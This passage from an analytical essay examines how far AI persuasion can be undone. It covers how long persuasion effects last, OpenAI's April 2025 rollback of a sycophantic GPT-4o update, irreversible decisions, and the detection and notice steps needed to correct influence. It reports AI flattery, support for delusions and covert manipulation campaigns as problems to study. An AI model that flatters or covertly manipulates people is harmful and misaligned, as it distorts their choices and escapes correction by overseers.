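Most AI persuasion also fades without any correction, but the speed varies. In a small study of moral judgements, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot's influence had not clearly shrunk after two weeks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect on political views remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 14% of the effect remained after five to ten months. These studies covered different subjects and models, so their results can't be combined into a single rate of decline, but they suggest that a conversation can sway someone for weeks and have little effect by the following year. Regular conversations could renew the effect before it fades.

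A correction has to last nearly as long as the influence it is meant to cancel. In the first conspiracy experiment, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points and the correction lowered it by 19.2. If a share *a* of the first change and a share *b* of the second remain some time later, the net effect is

13.6*a* − 19.2*b*.

The false belief rises back above its starting level if *b*, the remaining share of the correction's effect, is less than about 0.71 times *a*, the remaining share of the original influence. For example, if 40% of the original influence remained after a month, at least 28% of the correction's effect would have to remain to prevent this. Costello and colleagues did not measure either share, so we cannot tell from their results whether the conspiracy beliefs would return.

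### Five days in April 2025

The best-documented reversal of an AI system involves flattery that OpenAI had not intended. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model's replies as aimed at pleasing people by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

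The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Testing before the release had missed the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' concerns.

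Complaints spread quickly after the release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users, AI experts and former executives were concerned that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had also concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first and paying users later on Tuesday 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The rollback ended about five days after the first release.

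OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let problems with a model's personality or honesty block a release even when user ratings were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle changes.

### If the flattery had been subtler

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. The company caught the mistake quickly because the flattery was obvious. A version that flattered people half as much would probably have passed the same tests, since users liked being flattered, and it would have drawn fewer complaints. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations suggests that the most misled users might not have complained at all.

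A milder fault can do more harm if it lasts longer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Suppose the flattering version led one user in 100,000 into a serious mistake each week. That would be 5,000 people a week, or about 3,600 in five days. A version that harmed a tenth as many people each week but stayed in use for six months would harm about 13,000. These rates are invented, but a fault with a lower rate of harm would still do more in total if it lasted long enough.

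A gradual change would also be harder to roll back. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each had added a little flattery, restoring the previous version would have removed only the last addition. To remove more, OpenAI would have had to work out which older version was sound, and restoring it would have discarded a year of improvements.

### Decisions that outlast the belief

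Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o did not undo what people had done on the later version's advice. Someone who had sent her sister an angry message on its advice could apologise, but her sister would still have read it. OpenAI's public accounts of the rollback do not mention any effort to contact people who might have acted on bad advice.

A person can change a belief alone, but a decision is usually harder to undo because other people respond to it and make decisions of their own. An analyst who realises that an agent talked her into a poor measure of farm productivity can easily change a draft report. But if the cooperative has already acted on the report by closing its advisory service, and the advisers have found other jobs, correcting the report will not bring them back.

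A shop can refund a payment, but a fraudster may have moved the money within hours. Votes are especially hard to reverse because the ballot is secret. Officials cannot pick out the ballots of people a chatbot misled, and a voter who changes her mind cannot withdraw hers. Officials could only repeat the whole election, which would also cancel the votes of everyone the chatbot had not influenced.

The effects of a decision can also outlast the influence behind it. In the charity experiment, the persuasion wore off within months, but the first donations had already gone to Save the Children.

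Acting on a false belief can also make a person less willing to give it up. That may be why the people in Anthropic's study who had acted on a false belief still approved of the conversations that led to it, although they may not have discovered that it was false.

A false belief does not always lead to action. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Claude, Gemini and Grok made people believe the theories much more strongly, but did not reliably make them more willing to post in support. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake, which would not be the case for a private purchase or a secret vote.

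### Preparing to reverse a mistake

Restoring an older model has had the most convincing real test, since OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of people to one in about a day. A company can do this only if it has kept the old model and its instructions and still controls the service. It cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

A cooling-off period lets someone cancel a decision before it becomes final. None of the AI experiments tested one directly. The closest evidence is from the shopping study, where only about one in seven of those who had kept a book gave it up after learning which books were sponsored. Waiting on its own may not help much either. If AI's influence on buyers lasts as long as its influence on moral judgements did, it will still be there after two weeks. A delay would mainly help by giving a friend, a bank or a journalist time to provide new information.

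Logs record what a system told people, which helps in correcting misleading claims later. In the conspiracy experiments, the correcting model needed the full conversation to identify which claims to rebut, though nobody compared corrections made with and without a log. Transcripts marked with how much each person was persuaded could also help someone train a more persuasive AI, which is partly why the UK AI Security Institute does not allow most transcripts from the experiments with debaters and canvassers to be shared. A company could reduce this risk by recording only which version and instructions each account received. It could then identify the people who needed a notice, but could not tell them which sentences had been misleading.

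Researchers have tested notices to affected people mainly as debriefings at the end of a study, when everyone is still present, rather than as messages that a company sends to its customers weeks later. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong, so a useful notice would identify the conversation and rebut the claims made in it. Vague notices can do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky only reminded people that deepfakes exist, people became less willing to believe a real video as well.

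### Finding the people who were influenced

All these corrections depend on somebody discovering the influence, working out whom it affected and reaching those people. Each step loses some of them. If the steps are independent, the share of influenced people who recover is

*D* × *K* × *R* × *C*

where *D* is the chance that anyone detects the campaign, *K* the share of affected people the records identify, *R* the share of those whom a notice reaches, and *C* the share whose beliefs it corrects.

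Greene and Murphy's first study gives some idea of how hard it is to reach people again. Of the 4,228 people who completed it, 2,282 left a valid email address and 1,738 (41% of the original group) completed the follow-up a week later. Reading a notice takes less effort than completing a survey, so a company might reach a larger share, especially if the notice appeared inside the chatbot. People who had stopped using the service would be harder to reach, just as the moderators' announcement about the Reddit experiment could easily have missed readers who had left the forum.

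With *R* at 41%, suppose that investigators have a 50% chance of detecting a campaign, that records identify 80% of those affected, and that the correction works for 90% of the people it reaches. Then

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.41 × 0.9 ≈ 15%.

A perfect correction would raise this only to about 16%, while certain detection would double it to about 30%. For a careful campaign with a 10% chance of detection, the figure is 3%. Research on better corrections is therefore much less useful without better detection and record-keeping.

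Perfect manipulation would reduce the share to zero, because nobody would know there was anything to correct. Only protections that don't depend on discovery would remain, such as the natural fading of persuasion, routine delays before large payments, and models that refuse to argue for falsehoods. These could weaken an undetected campaign, but they could not recover a vote already cast or money already spent.
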